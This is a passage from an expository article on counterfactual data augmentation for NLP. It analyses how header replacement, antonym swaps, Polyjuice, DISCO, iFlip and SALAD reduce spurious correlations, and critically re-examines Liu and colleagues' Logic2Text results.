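An attention mask makes the brackets easier to follow, but it gives a model no new evidence that the noun after "highest" depends on them. Liu and colleagues supply that evidence by adding counterfactual examples to the training set, a method called *counterfactual data augmentation*. Writing these examples by hand is slow. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, cite a figure of four to five minutes per example from earlier work on other tasks. At that rate, editing each of the 8,566 training examples in Logic2Text once would take between 570 and 715 hours, so it makes sense to automate the editing.

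### Three kinds of edit

An editor can change the words that determine the label and flip the label to match. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of a negative Amazon review, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Many negative reviews in the data contain "free", so a classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of a negative review. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" produces a positive review that contains "free", which is evidence against the shortcut.

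Another option is to change the suspected shortcut and keep the label. Replacing "free" with "cheap" in a negative review leaves it negative, so the model trains on the same label with and without "free".

Both edits can balance a dataset equally well. Suppose the formatting mark from the earlier numerical example appears on 900 of 1,000 texts in class 0 and 100 of 1,000 in class 1. If an editor copies every text, rewrites the copy's content, flips its label and leaves the mark alone, class 1 gains 900 marked texts and class 0 gains 100. The gains are the same if the editor instead adds or removes the mark in each copy and keeps the label. Each class then has 1,000 marked texts out of 2,000, so the mark no longer predicts the class.

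Changing the mark removes only a shortcut that somebody already suspected. Rewriting the content also balances every other feature the editor left alone, including shortcuts nobody has noticed. But the editor must find everything in the text that really determines the label, because the copy trains the model to ignore whatever stays the same.

In text generation, the output is a text rather than a label that can be flipped or kept. Changing the input usually changes what the output should say, so the editor has to change both together. Training on the edited pairs teaches the model which parts of the output depend on which parts of the input.

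In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) use edits of this type to train small models to answer questions about a passage. GPT-4o-mini proposes a new answer of the same type as the original, such as another person or date, then rewrites the passage as little as possible to support it. Kehelella and Dutta keep an example only if a larger "teacher" model also gives the new answer and seeing the edited passage makes that answer more predictable. A small model could learn from the discarded examples to answer without relying on the passage. T5 trained on 32 pairs of original and edited examples gave exactly the right answer on TriviaQA 8.77 percentage points more often than T5 trained on the same budget of originals alone. Their aim was to train small models cheaply, so this gain doesn't measure how many shortcuts the edits removed.

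### Replacing headers in Logic2Text

Liu and colleagues also change input and output together, but with a much simpler program:

1. Look for a header in the logical form that also appears word for word in the reference sentence. If there is none, discard the example.
2. Choose a replacement for that header.
3. Put the replacement in both the logical form and the sentence, and leave everything else alone.
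4. Train on the originals and the edited copies together, with the same objective as before.

If the hockey example were in the training set, its reference sentence would say that the game on November 17th "recorded the highest attendance". The word "date" isn't in the sentence, so only "attendance" qualifies. Replacing it with "assist", a header that Liu and colleagues use in their own illustration, gives this form:

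`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; assist } ; date } ; november 17 } = true`

The new sentence says that the game "recorded the highest assist", where the natural wording is "the most assists". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated sentences can be unnatural and that adding more of them may make the model less fluent.

The new form is also no longer true, because the hockey table has no column for assists. This does no harm here because their models don't take the table's rows as input, but it would matter for a model that does.

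There are three strategies for choosing the replacement. *Random* uses an arbitrary string, such as "xqvt". The rationale is that a model should be able to repeat obscure headers, as a layperson does when describing a technical table. An arbitrary string isn't associated with any operator, so the model can only get it right by copying it. But the string also stands out, so a model could learn to copy whatever looks odd without checking which operator it belongs to.

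*Disturb* uses another real header. According to the paper's main text, this header is drawn from all headers in the training set, but according to the appendix, it is drawn only from those of the same data type (string, number or time). *Mix* alternates between Random and Disturb. Disturb worked better than Random, and Mix worked slightly better than Disturb.

The limit on data types prevents sentences about "the highest date", but it also means that "attendance" can become "assist" and never "date". GPT-2 got `argmax` over dates wrong in the hockey test, and with this limit the model has to generalize to dates from swaps between numbers.

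### Which correlations header replacement breaks

Liu and colleagues say these copies remove the backdoor path L ← U → Y, where U is the annotators' preferences. A random draw overrides those preferences, as the coin flip did for the icons in the forum example, but only for the header that the program replaces.

The earlier example with ten possible headers shows the size of the effect. "Attendance" followed "the highest" in 90% of the original sentences. Suppose the program draws each of the ten headers equally often:

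| Edited copies per original | Share of "attendance" after "the highest" | Lowest average error without reading the form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.79 |
| 5 | 23% | 2.23 |
| Edited copies only | 10% | 2.30 |

With a single copy per original, always favouring "attendance" achieves only about a fifth of the possible error reduction, compared with three quarters before. A model that reads the form correctly still has zero error, so training should favour it much more strongly.

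However, a model can also lower its error without learning to read the brackets. The edited hockey form contains "assist" and "date" but no longer "attendance". A model could keep writing "the highest attendance" whenever "attendance" is present and copy an unfamiliar header otherwise. It would get the edited example right but still fail on LCD, where the familiar header often remains in the form as a distractor.

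Only some edits contradict this rule. Suppose a form applies `argmax` to "goals", and its sentence states that the game with the most goals had 12 assists. If Disturb replaces "assists" with "attendance", the form contains both `argmax` and "attendance", but the sentence must still describe the game with the most goals. Random can't produce such a case, because its strings are never real headers. This may be one reason Random helped less.

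The program never replaces operators, and exact matching couldn't find them because the sentence contains "highest" rather than "argmax". The link between `argmax` and "highest" therefore remains as strong as before, even though the right word for `argmax` over dates is "latest". Links between the shape of the tree and the wording of the sentence also remain. Header replacement does not generate examples like the LCD one that changes `argmax` to `argmin`.

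SNOWBALL does alter operators, but its generator can write wrong sentences for the new forms. Header replacement mostly avoids this risk because it derives the new sentence mechanically from the old one. It can still go wrong when a word in the sentence matches a column header by accident. If a table has a column called "game" that gives each game's number, the program could turn "the game with the highest attendance" into "the assist with the highest attendance".

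The matching rule also has the side effect of training the model to repeat headers, because the program keeps only edited sentences that contain at least one header verbatim. Liu and colleagues found that their model repeated headers more often, even where a header was redundant.

### Swapping words for their opposites

For classification, the simplest way to flip a label is to replace words with their antonyms. The difficulty is knowing which words to replace. Wang and Culotta look for evidence in the training data itself:

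1. Train a simple classifier that gives each word a positive or negative weight, and list the words with large weights.
2. For each listed word, search for two documents with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from that word and another listed word. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" are such a pair.
3. Treat the word as a cause of the label if the best pair has a similarity above 0.95.
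4. Look up its antonyms, and keep only those whose weight has the opposite sign.
5. In every training document, replace all the words found in this way with antonyms, and flip the label.

The search was fairly precise. Human annotators had marked 27 of the 32 words it found in film reviews as real causes, and 19 of the 23 it found in book reviews. Retraining on the originals and the copies moved the weight of "free" closer to zero, from −1.41 to −0.92, and the weight of "terrible" further from it, from −1.28 to −2.34.

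They tested the method on ordinary film reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. The classifier in these tests was logistic regression, a much simpler model than GPT-2 or T5:

| Edited copies added to training | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Automatic, words found by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% |
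| Automatic, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% |

Training on automatically edited reviews raised the model's score by 12.9 points on edited reviews but lowered it by 7.4 points on ordinary ones. Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the spurious correlations that still hold in ordinary reviews, where a model that relies on them less does worse. But training on copies written by people produced a larger gain with no loss on ordinary reviews, so the quality of the automatic edits probably caused much of the loss.

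Missed words are a likely cause. The program found 32 causal words, whereas the annotators found 282. If it identifies "boring" but misses "predictable", it turns "boring and predictable" into "interesting and predictable" and labels the result positive. Training on that copy then teaches the classifier that "predictable" is not a criticism.

The gain was also smaller with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Training on automatically edited examples raised its accuracy on edited film reviews from 70.0% to 73.7% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones from 81.1% to 69.1%.

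### Training a model to edit

Replacing words with their antonyms can't produce edits such as changing "It is great for kids" to "It is great for no one". Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, to make a wider range of changes. The user gives it a sentence and can choose one of eight types of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion. The user can also leave blanks where the change should go, and Polyjuice fills them in.

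To filter out nonsense, Wu and colleagues then score each sentence with ordinary GPT-2 before and after the edit, and discard the new version if its log-probability has dropped by more than 10. Crowd workers judged between 76% and 86% of the edits fluent, depending on the dataset.

Polyjuice generates edits without a target label, so people still have to label them. Wu and colleagues estimate that this takes around 70% less effort than writing the examples from scratch. To test whether the edits helped more than additional originals, they trained one sentiment classifier on 4,000 originals and 2,000 edits, and another on 6,000 originals. Accuracy on film reviews that people had edited was 89.7% with the edits and 86.5% without. On the standard test set, accuracy was nearly equal, at 92.7% and 92.9%.

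In two other tasks, natural language inference and duplicate question detection, randomly chosen edits seemed no more useful than the same number of ordinary examples, so Wu and colleagues themselves chose where to edit. In "His surfboard is beneath him", for instance, they replaced the preposition with a blank, and Polyjuice filled in "next to". Automatic editing evidently saves a lot of typing, but it may still require someone who knows which changes matter for the task.

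They also warn that adding as many edited examples as originals can make the vocabulary less varied or introduce new biases. Liu and colleagues tried far more, up to 20 edited copies per original, and even trained on edited copies alone.

### Prompting a large model and filtering the results

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, removed human labelling altogether. They worked on natural language inference, and their method edits the premise:

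1. A parser splits the premise into phrases.
2. For each phrase in turn, the program leaves a blank and asks GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, to fill it so that the pair gets a chosen new label. Nobody knows in advance which phrase can change the label, so the program tries them all.
3. Simple rules remove suspicious edits, such as those that repeat the instructions, add common negation words or make the premise overlap too much with the hypothesis.
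4. A teacher model that specialises in inference compares the pair before and after the edit.

If P is the original premise, P′ the edited one, H the hypothesis and l′ the new label, the teacher's score is

$$\Delta_{l'} = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H).$$

In an invented example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music". If GPT-3 changes "playing a guitar" to "sleeping" and the teacher's probability of contradiction rises from 0.03 to 0.93, the score is 0.90, and the edit passes.

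The teacher can rely on the same shortcuts that the new data are supposed to remove. If it has learned to associate "not" with contradiction, it will accept a premise with an added "not" as a contradiction even when the premise doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The rules against negation words and high overlap guard against this, but they only cover shortcuts that researchers already know about.

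The method produced 75,000 examples. Models trained with them were about 6 percentage points more accurate on difficult robustness tests than models trained without augmentation, and about 2 points more accurate on data from other sources.

A prompted model also has to be good at the task itself. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 edit examples for four tasks and trained small models on the results. In sentiment analysis, GPT-3.5 was up to 93% accurate, and its edits raised the small models' accuracy by about 11 points. On TACRED, a difficult dataset about relations between people, organisations and other entities, it scored only 22%, and its edits lowered the small models' score by about 4 points. This pattern is plausible, because a model that can't recognise the right label will struggle to write an example for it.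 But the evidence comes from only four tasks, which also differ in other ways, such as the number of possible labels.

### Correcting edits through feedback

Polyjuice and DISCO discard failed edits. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, try to repair them with a method called iFlip. A language model writes a first edit, and a classifier, usually BERT, predicts its label. If the prediction isn't the intended label, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the language model's own written criticism. The process stops as soon as the classifier predicts the intended label, because further rounds can spoil a successful edit.

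When Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, edited news articles using written feedback, it changed the topic classifier's prediction in 90.0% of cases. The best of three earlier methods did so in 63.6% with the same model. For edits to premises in natural language inference, the rates were 56.6% with feedback and 40.2% with the best earlier method.

All these percentages count changes in the classifier's prediction, which is appropriate for explaining a classifier but risky for making training data. Suppose a classifier calls the review of the free book negative mainly because of "free". The feedback will then list "free" as an important word. Replacing it might change the prediction to positive, although the book still sounds boring. Adding this example to the training set as positive would strengthen the shortcut. Wang and colleagues report that training on their edits improved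 accuracy on both ordinary and human-edited test sets, so such cases evidently didn't dominate. Checking a sample of the labels by hand would show how common they are.

### Teaching with both kinds of copy

*SALAD* makes label-keeping copies by hiding a few words in each text that are irrelevant to the label, choosing different ones in every pass through the data. To find irrelevant words, it deletes all words of one class, such as verbs or determiners, and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls. If the fall is very small, it treats the class as irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini writes the label-flipping copies, with instructions to change only a few words.

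The training objective includes the usual classification error and a second term,

$$\max(0,\; d(x, x^{+}) - d(x, x^{-}) + \alpha),$$

where d is the distance between the model's representations of two texts, x⁺ is the label-keeping copy and x⁻ the label-flipping one. The term is zero once the flipped copy is further from the original than the other copy by at least the margin α.

With RoBERTa-large, SALAD raised average accuracy on six sentiment test sets from 88.2% to 93.1%. Accuracy on inference pairs that people had edited rose from 69.9% to 80.9%, but accuracy on difficult pairs from another dataset rose by less than one percentage point.

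Simply adding the label-flipping copies to the inference training set lowered average accuracy on the original and edited pairs from 78.7% to 71.4%, whereas the full method reached 84.7%. The new objective may explain the full method's better result, but a simpler possible explanation for the fall is that adding the copies reduced the share of neutral examples from a third to a fifth, because the program only turned entailments into contradictions and vice versa.

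### Judging an edit

A good counterfactual example has the intended label, differs little from the original and reads naturally. The *label flip rate* is the share of edits that have the intended label, and its meaning depends on who assigns the labels. Chen, Gao and colleagues had three people label each of 510 edited pairs without seeing the originals, and used the majority label. By this measure, 83.1% of DISCO's edits had the intended label, compared with 82.6% of edits written by people. DISCO did worse than people at writing contradictions, which people often produce by adding a negation.

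Researchers measure the size of an edit by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two texts, or by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. Neither measure is useful alone, because an editor that changes nothing gets a perfect score. In one of the iFlip comparisons, the method whose edited premises stayed closest to the originals changed the prediction in only 16.9% of cases.

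For fluency, the usual automatic measure is *perplexity*,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right),$$

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the text and p is the probability that a language model such as GPT-2 gives to each. If every token has a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. Lower values mean that the text is less surprising.

Surprising text isn't always bad, though, and Wu and colleagues note that a strict filter may also remove fluent edits. In Logic2Text, GPT-2 probably assigns "the highest attendance" a higher probability than most of its replacements, so a perplexity filter would tend to discard the rare pairs of operator and header and keep the common ones. This would restore part of the correlation that the edits were meant to break.

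An edit can score well on size and still be clumsy. One film reviewer wrote that they had never been so glad to see the ending credits. For *SALAD*, GPT-4o-mini reversed this to "Always have I been so happy to see the beginning credits roll". It also changed "long" to "short", although a good film can be long. A person who edited the same review kept "long" and changed "glad" to "sad".

### How faulty edits create new shortcuts

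Some edits have the wrong label. Li and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 changed a sentence about a flight departing from an airport into one about a flight arriving at an airport. The airport is now the destination, but GPT-3.5 gave the relation in the wrong direction, as if the flight were the destination. Random mistakes of this kind mostly add noise, but if a generator makes the same mistake whenever a certain word appears, a model trained on its output can learn the mistake as a rule.

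Generated examples can introduce shortcuts even when their labels are correct, because edits can leave traces in the text. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of Polyjuice's output still contained placeholder words for blanks, which had to be removed before people rated the examples. If such words were more common in examples with one label, a classifier could use them as a shortcut.

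A lack of variety has the same effect. *AutoCAD* (2022) points out that even human edits can strengthen existing spurious features or introduce new ones when the editors keep making similar changes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 entailments and 1,000 contradictions, and "not" appears in 50 of each. An editor turns every entailment into a contradiction, adding "not" to 300 that didn't have it, and turns every contradiction into an entailment by other means, leaving any "not" in place. Together, the original and edited examples have "not" in 400 contradictions but only 100 entailments. The share of examples with "not" that are contradictions has risen from 50% to 80%, even though every label is correct.

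Gardner and colleagues' word-count test would easily detect this before training, with a z of about 13. It would miss traces that don't depend on single words, such as a preference for short sentences or one type of grammar.

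## What the two remedies achieved on Logic2Text

Liu and colleagues published their results in December 2022. They trained every model on a single consumer graphics card. They added the attention mask and the edited training examples to GPT-2 and T5, then compared these models with plain GPT-2 and T5, as well as with the pointer-generator network and SNOWBALL. Both versions of T5 started from CodeT5, so pre-training on code can't explain the difference between them.

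| Model | BLEC*, standard test | BLEC*, LCD | Relative fall | Human check, standard test | Human check, LCD | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.17 | 28.18 | 54% | 71 | 31 | 56% |
| GPT-2 with both remedies | 71.70 | 48.83 | 32% | 79 | 43 | 46% |
| T5 | 71.61 | 41.78 | 42% | 83 | 41 | 51% |
| T5 with both remedies | 83.42 | 59.58 | 28% | 84 | 71 | 15% |
| SNOWBALL | 72.89 | 51.92 | 29% | 77 | 52 | 32% |

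On LCD's 809 examples, the number of sentences that pass BLEC* rises from 338 to 482 for T5 and from 228 to 395 for GPT-2. Neither model scores lower on the standard test, which is unusual because removing a shortcut often reduces accuracy somewhat where the shortcut still works.

Liu and colleagues measure robustness by the relative fall, the percentage of its standard score that a model loses on LCD. The improved T5 loses 28%, about the same as SNOWBALL (29%), which has no attention mask and gets none of the header replacements. In points, SNOWBALL falls slightly less, by 21.0 against 23.8. SNOWBALL was also at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues had to reduce its batch size and search width to fit in GPU memory.

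The relative fall is a poor measure on its own, because a model can improve it by scoring worse on the standard test. T5 with only the mask scores lower than plain T5 on both test sets, yet its relative fall is 40% instead of 42%. The scores on LCD are more informative, and the improved T5 beats SNOWBALL there by 7.7 points on BLEC* and by 19 in the human check.

### How certain the human figures are

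Each human figure comes from 100 sentences, so chance matters. If the two models' samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}.$$

For T5 on LCD, with shares of 0.41 and 0.71, the standard error of the difference is 0.067. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-point gain is therefore about 17 to 43 points, and even a 17-point gain would be substantial.

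GPT-2's gain of 12 points has an interval of about −1 to 25, so the human check alone doesn't establish that the remedies helped GPT-2 on LCD. The improved T5's lead over SNOWBALL has an interval of about 6 to 32 points. If every model was evaluated on the same 100 examples, comparing the models example by example would be more precise, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

These intervals cover only random sampling error, not errors of judgement by whoever checked the sentences. Liu and colleagues don't mention a second checker or any attempt to hide which model wrote each sentence. A lenient checker probably couldn't account for a gain of 30 points, but might account for a gain of 12.

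### Which remedy did the work

To separate the two remedies, Liu and colleagues trained each model with only one of them. The BLEC* scores were:

| Training | T5, standard test | T5, LCD | GPT-2, standard test | GPT-2, LCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 71.61 | 41.78 | 61.17 | 28.18 |
| Mask only | 65.93 | 39.80 | 61.72 | 34.48 |
| Edited examples only | 69.87 | 47.84 | 69.60 | 42.15 |
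| Both | 83.42 | 59.58 | 71.70 | 48.83 |

With GPT-2, the mask alone adds 6.3 points on LCD and the edited examples alone add 14.0. Together they add 20.7, close to the sum of 20.3, as one would expect if the two remedies work separately.

T5's results are much stranger. On LCD, the mask alone lowers its score by 2.0 points and the edited examples alone raise it by 6.1, which would sum to a gain of 4.1, but together they raise it by 17.8. On the standard test, each remedy alone lowers the score, by 5.7 and 1.7 points respectively, but together they raise it by 11.8.

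The remedies may depend on each other in T5. During pre-training, every token in its encoder could attend to every other, and the mask removes most of those connections at once. The 8,566 original examples may be too few for T5 to adapt, while the edited copies give it more training with the mask. GPT-2 has less to adjust to because its tokens never attended to later ones. If this is right, training a masked T5 for longer on the original examples should also improve it, which would be easy to check.

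Another possible explanation is that the runs differed in more than the mask. Liu and colleagues don't say how many edited copies the run without the mask received, and that number matters a great deal for T5. The header errors offer some evidence for this explanation. The gap between BLEC and BLEC* is the share of sentences that fail on headers alone, and header replacement should reduce it. On the standard test, training with edited examples only lowers this share from 22.4% to 15.4% in GPT-2 but raises it from 16.4% to 18.0% in T5, where adding the mask then reduces it to 6.5%.

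Sampling error in the test set is unlikely to explain the result. The joint gain on LCD exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 13.7 points, and sampling error on 809 examples could account for about seven. But Liu and colleagues give one score per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs, which could be large when fine-tuning on so little data. The claim that T5 needs both remedies therefore depends on two surprisingly low scores, each apparently from a single run.

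### How many edited copies, and of what kind

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of edited copies for each original example in T5's training data:

| Edited copies per original | BLEC*, standard test | BLEC*, LCD | BLEC, LCD | BLEU, standard test | BLEU, LCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.61 | 41.78 | 70.58 | 30.41 | 23.69 |
| 1 | 74.82 | 46.97 | 72.44 | 30.35 | 21.85 |
| 5 | 79.69 | 56.98 | 76.02 | 28.64 | 22.79 |
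| 10 | 79.30 | 57.35 | 72.44 | 26.89 | 22.05 |
| 20 | 82.88 | 59.46 | 73.30 | 28.02 | 22.29 |
| Edited copies only | 83.42 | 59.58 | 72.68 | 27.19 | 23.68 |

The scores in the last row are identical to those of the full T5 model. The model that produced the main result therefore seems to have trained on no original examples, although the paper's training objective adds the edited copies to the originals.

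The first row is identical to plain T5, which has no mask, while the full model in the last row has one. The difference between these rows therefore reflects both the mask and the edited copies, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether the rows in between use the mask. The last row should be compared with the masked T5 without edited copies, which scores 39.80 on LCD. The edited copies raise that score by 19.8 points.

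Most of the improvement comes from the first five copies per original, which bring the score on LCD to 56.98. Further copies add 2.6 points, or 21 sentences. Five copies also give the best LCD score in the table on BLEC, which ignores headers.

Liu and colleagues treat BLEU as a measure of fluency and conclude that more edited copies make the text less fluent. BLEU falls from 30.41 to 27.19 on the standard test but ends where it began on LCD. A fluent sentence can also score badly if its wording differs from the reference. Asking people how natural the sentences sound would have been more useful, especially for a model trained only on mechanically edited ones. Liu and colleagues do concede that the model writes correct but clumsy sentences for some headers it hasn't seen.

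The headline scores may also be slightly optimistic. The first and last rows match the main test results exactly, so these comparisons appear to use the test sets, and Liu and colleagues report the best-scoring setting as their method. The neighbouring settings score nearly as well, so choosing the best one can't account for much of the gain.

The three ways of choosing a replacement header give a cleaner comparison, because the row without edited copies matches the masked T5:

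| Replacement header | BLEC*, standard test | BLEC*, LCD | BLEC, LCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edited copies | 65.93 | 39.80 | 66.13 |
| Random (an arbitrary string) | 75.00 | 47.34 | 64.77 |
| Disturb (another real header) | 79.67 | 59.20 | 72.44 |
| Mix (both in turn) | 83.42 | 59.58 | 72.68 |

Disturb and Mix differ by three sentences on LCD, too small a difference to be meaningful. Random and Disturb differ by nearly 12 points, which fits the earlier argument that a training example can put a familiar header in the wrong place only if it uses a real header.

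### Better reading or more copying

The most serious doubt about these results is that the method may teach T5 to repeat headers rather than to read the logical form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra copying affects the standard test scores. A good sentence fails BLEC* if it leaves out a redundant header, so a model can score higher by repeating more headers without understanding the logical form any better.

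Splitting the LCD scores by type of failure shows how much of the gain concerns headers:

| Model, on LCD | Fails on operators or numbers | Fails on headers alone | Passes BLEC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 29.4% | 28.8% | 41.8% |
| T5 with both remedies | 27.3% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-2 | 41.0% | 30.8% | 28.2% |
| GPT-2 with both remedies | 33.3% | 17.9% | 48.8% |

Of T5's 17.8-point gain, 15.7 points come from fewer failures on headers alone. Learning which header belongs to `argmax` would reduce these failures, because a model that chooses the wrong header often leaves out the right one. Merely learning to mention every header in the input would also reduce them.

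People checking the sentences can distinguish copied headers from correctly used ones, because a sentence that contains both headers in the wrong roles doesn't agree with its logical form. On the standard test, T5's BLEC* score rises by 11.8 points but its human score rises by only one, with an interval from about −9 to 11. This suggests that much or all of the BLEC* gain there comes from copying. On LCD, the human score rises by 30 points, more than the BLEC* gain of 17.8. More copying alone couldn't produce that rise in the human score.

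GPT-2's BLEC* score on LCD rises by 20.7 points, but its human score rises by only 12, with an interval that includes zero. Copying may well account for a good part of GPT-2's improvement.

The human check covers only the full models, not the runs with one remedy or the different replacement strategies, so the evidence for the separate contributions comes entirely from a score that copying inflates. On LCD, Random scores 7.5 points higher on BLEC* than the masked T5 without edited copies but 1.4 points lower on BLEC, so its whole gain comes from mentioning headers. Disturb scores another 11.9 points higher than Random on BLEC* and 7.7 points higher on BLEC, which suggests that T5 learns something from real headers beyond how to copy.

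The same doubt applies to the results on complicated logical forms. Liu and colleagues measured how many tokens of the logical form were missing from the generated sentence, as a share of the form's length. This share grows with the number of nodes in the form for plain T5 but stays fairly low for the improved T5, and depth has a similar effect. The improved model does slightly worse on shallow forms, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the confounder rarely affecting simple forms. The doubt arises because longer forms contain more words to leave out, and a model that copies more will leave out fewer of them whether or not it captures the tree structure.

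Two published examples suggest that some of the improvement on complicated forms is real. One form asks for the largest population among places in Guam with an area below 10 square kilometres. The baseline wrote "the highest population in area km square is 5845", which includes both headers but omits the condition. The improved model wrote "the highest population in guam with area km square less than 10". The other form counts a racing driver's seasons after 1975 with less than one point, which the baseline turned into a statement about the 1975 season. Copying more headers would not have fixed either sentence. However, Liu and colleagues chose these examples to show their method at its best.

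More recent work confirms that mentioning the right columns is a weak sign of accuracy. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to write statements with words like "all" and "most" about 100 synthetic tables. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is several years newer than GPT-2, referred only to things that were in the tables, but just 48.7% of its statements were true. The models had no logical form to follow, and language models wrote the programs that checked the statements, so the figure isn't comparable with those for T5.

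### What later work adds

The data are public, but nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, and no later work seems to have used LCD. Trigg and Hougen's detailed 2025 survey, *Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, describes only DCVED, a system from 2021, in its section on causal methods. DCVED learns one hidden variable for the information a sentence needs and another for misleading patterns, such as names that are frequent in a table but irrelevant to the sentence. It then generates several candidate sentences by varying the second variable and keeps the one a trained model rates as most consistent with the table.

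Later systems mostly address a different problem, how to work without logical forms written by people. *Automatic Logical Forms improve fidelity in Table-to-Text generation* (2023) generates the forms automatically but still uses the GPT-2 model of Chen and colleagues to turn them into sentences. Any shortcut in that model would carry over, and a better logical form wouldn't help if the model then produced a sentence that didn't match it.

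Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LogToP*, withhold the human-made form because they regard supplying it as "leaking the answer". Their models get the table, the type of logic and the relevant cells, and must write a tree of operations before the sentence. This also uses hierarchical structure, and it seems to help. For nine of ten models given five worked examples in the prompt, asking for the tree raised the share of sentences that a classifier judged to follow from the table. The share rose from 81.4% to 89.5% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It fell slightly for the tenth model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but not after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned that model on tasks about tables.

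These scores can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, both because the inputs differ and because a sentence can be true of the table without expressing the logical form the model was given. If a model ignored the edited hockey form and wrote that the game on November 17th drew the largest crowd, its sentence would pass any test of whether the table supports it, but the model would have made the mistake that LCD is meant to catch.

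Two evaluations come closer, because they give newer models the logical form. In *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs*, Borisova, Barth and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on Logic2Text without fine-tuning. The models' average scores on Logic2Text were the second best among the six datasets. But the scores measured only similarity to the reference sentence, which can be high even when a single wrong header changes the meaning.

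Trigg (2026), in *Trustworthy Language from Structured Evidence*, tests models more thoroughly, using 700 examples from the development and test sets of Logic2Text, which are also the source of LCD. The test has four parts: a model has to carry out a logical form step by step on the table, write a sentence for it, name the type of logic in that sentence, and write a new sentence without being given a form. Models often wrote faithful sentences but failed to name the operation behind them, for example by confusing a ranking with a superlative. Trigg also found that the ranking of the models could change with the automatic checker, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on BLEC* either.

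None of this shows how a current large model would do on LCD, since the examples in both evaluations are unedited. A prompted model has one advantage over the GPT-2 and T5 of 2022, because it hasn't just been fine-tuned on thousands of sentences in which "highest" goes with "attendance". But its training data includes a lot of sports writing, where the two words surely also go together. Running such a model on the 809 examples would cost very little. A person would then need to check which header goes with which operator in each generated sentence, preferably without knowing which model wrote it.

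## When counterfactual training data improves robustness and when it does not

The edited copies seem to have helped T5 on Logic2Text, but the evidence comes from one dataset and apparently one training run per setting. Researchers have tested counterfactual training data much more widely in text classification, where it has made some models far more robust, had no effect on others and made a few worse. Much of the difference depends on which features the edits change.

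### Human edits to film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit existing examples so that a different label would apply. For sentiment analysis, they gave each of about 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative, to two workers. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and change nothing else. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review, which left 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

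They then trained several classifiers on different mixtures. The table shows accuracy for a support vector machine (SVM), which simply gives each word a weight, and for BERT:

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
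| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

An SVM trained on original reviews does no better than guessing on reviews that workers revised to reverse the sentiment, and one trained on the revised reviews does almost as badly on the originals. The word weights explain these results, since the SVM used "horror", which went with negative sentiment in the original reviews, and "romantic", which went with positive. Workers left "horror" in place when they revised a horror review, so the word no longer predicts the label when the two sets are combined.

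BERT relied much less on such words to begin with, but training on revisions still helped. When half of its training reviews were revisions, it scored 9 points higher on revised reviews and 1.7 points lower on original ones than when it was trained on the same number of reviews, all originals. Adding the revisions to 19,000 originals did not lower its score on original reviews.

The same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions, so a model could do well on revised reviews partly by learning how these workers write. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time, so the edits do leave traces. Their tests on text from other sources are therefore more convincing. Compared with training on the same number of originals, training on originals and revisions combined raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon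 reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The combined data gave the better result in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model and these three sources.

### The same method on inference

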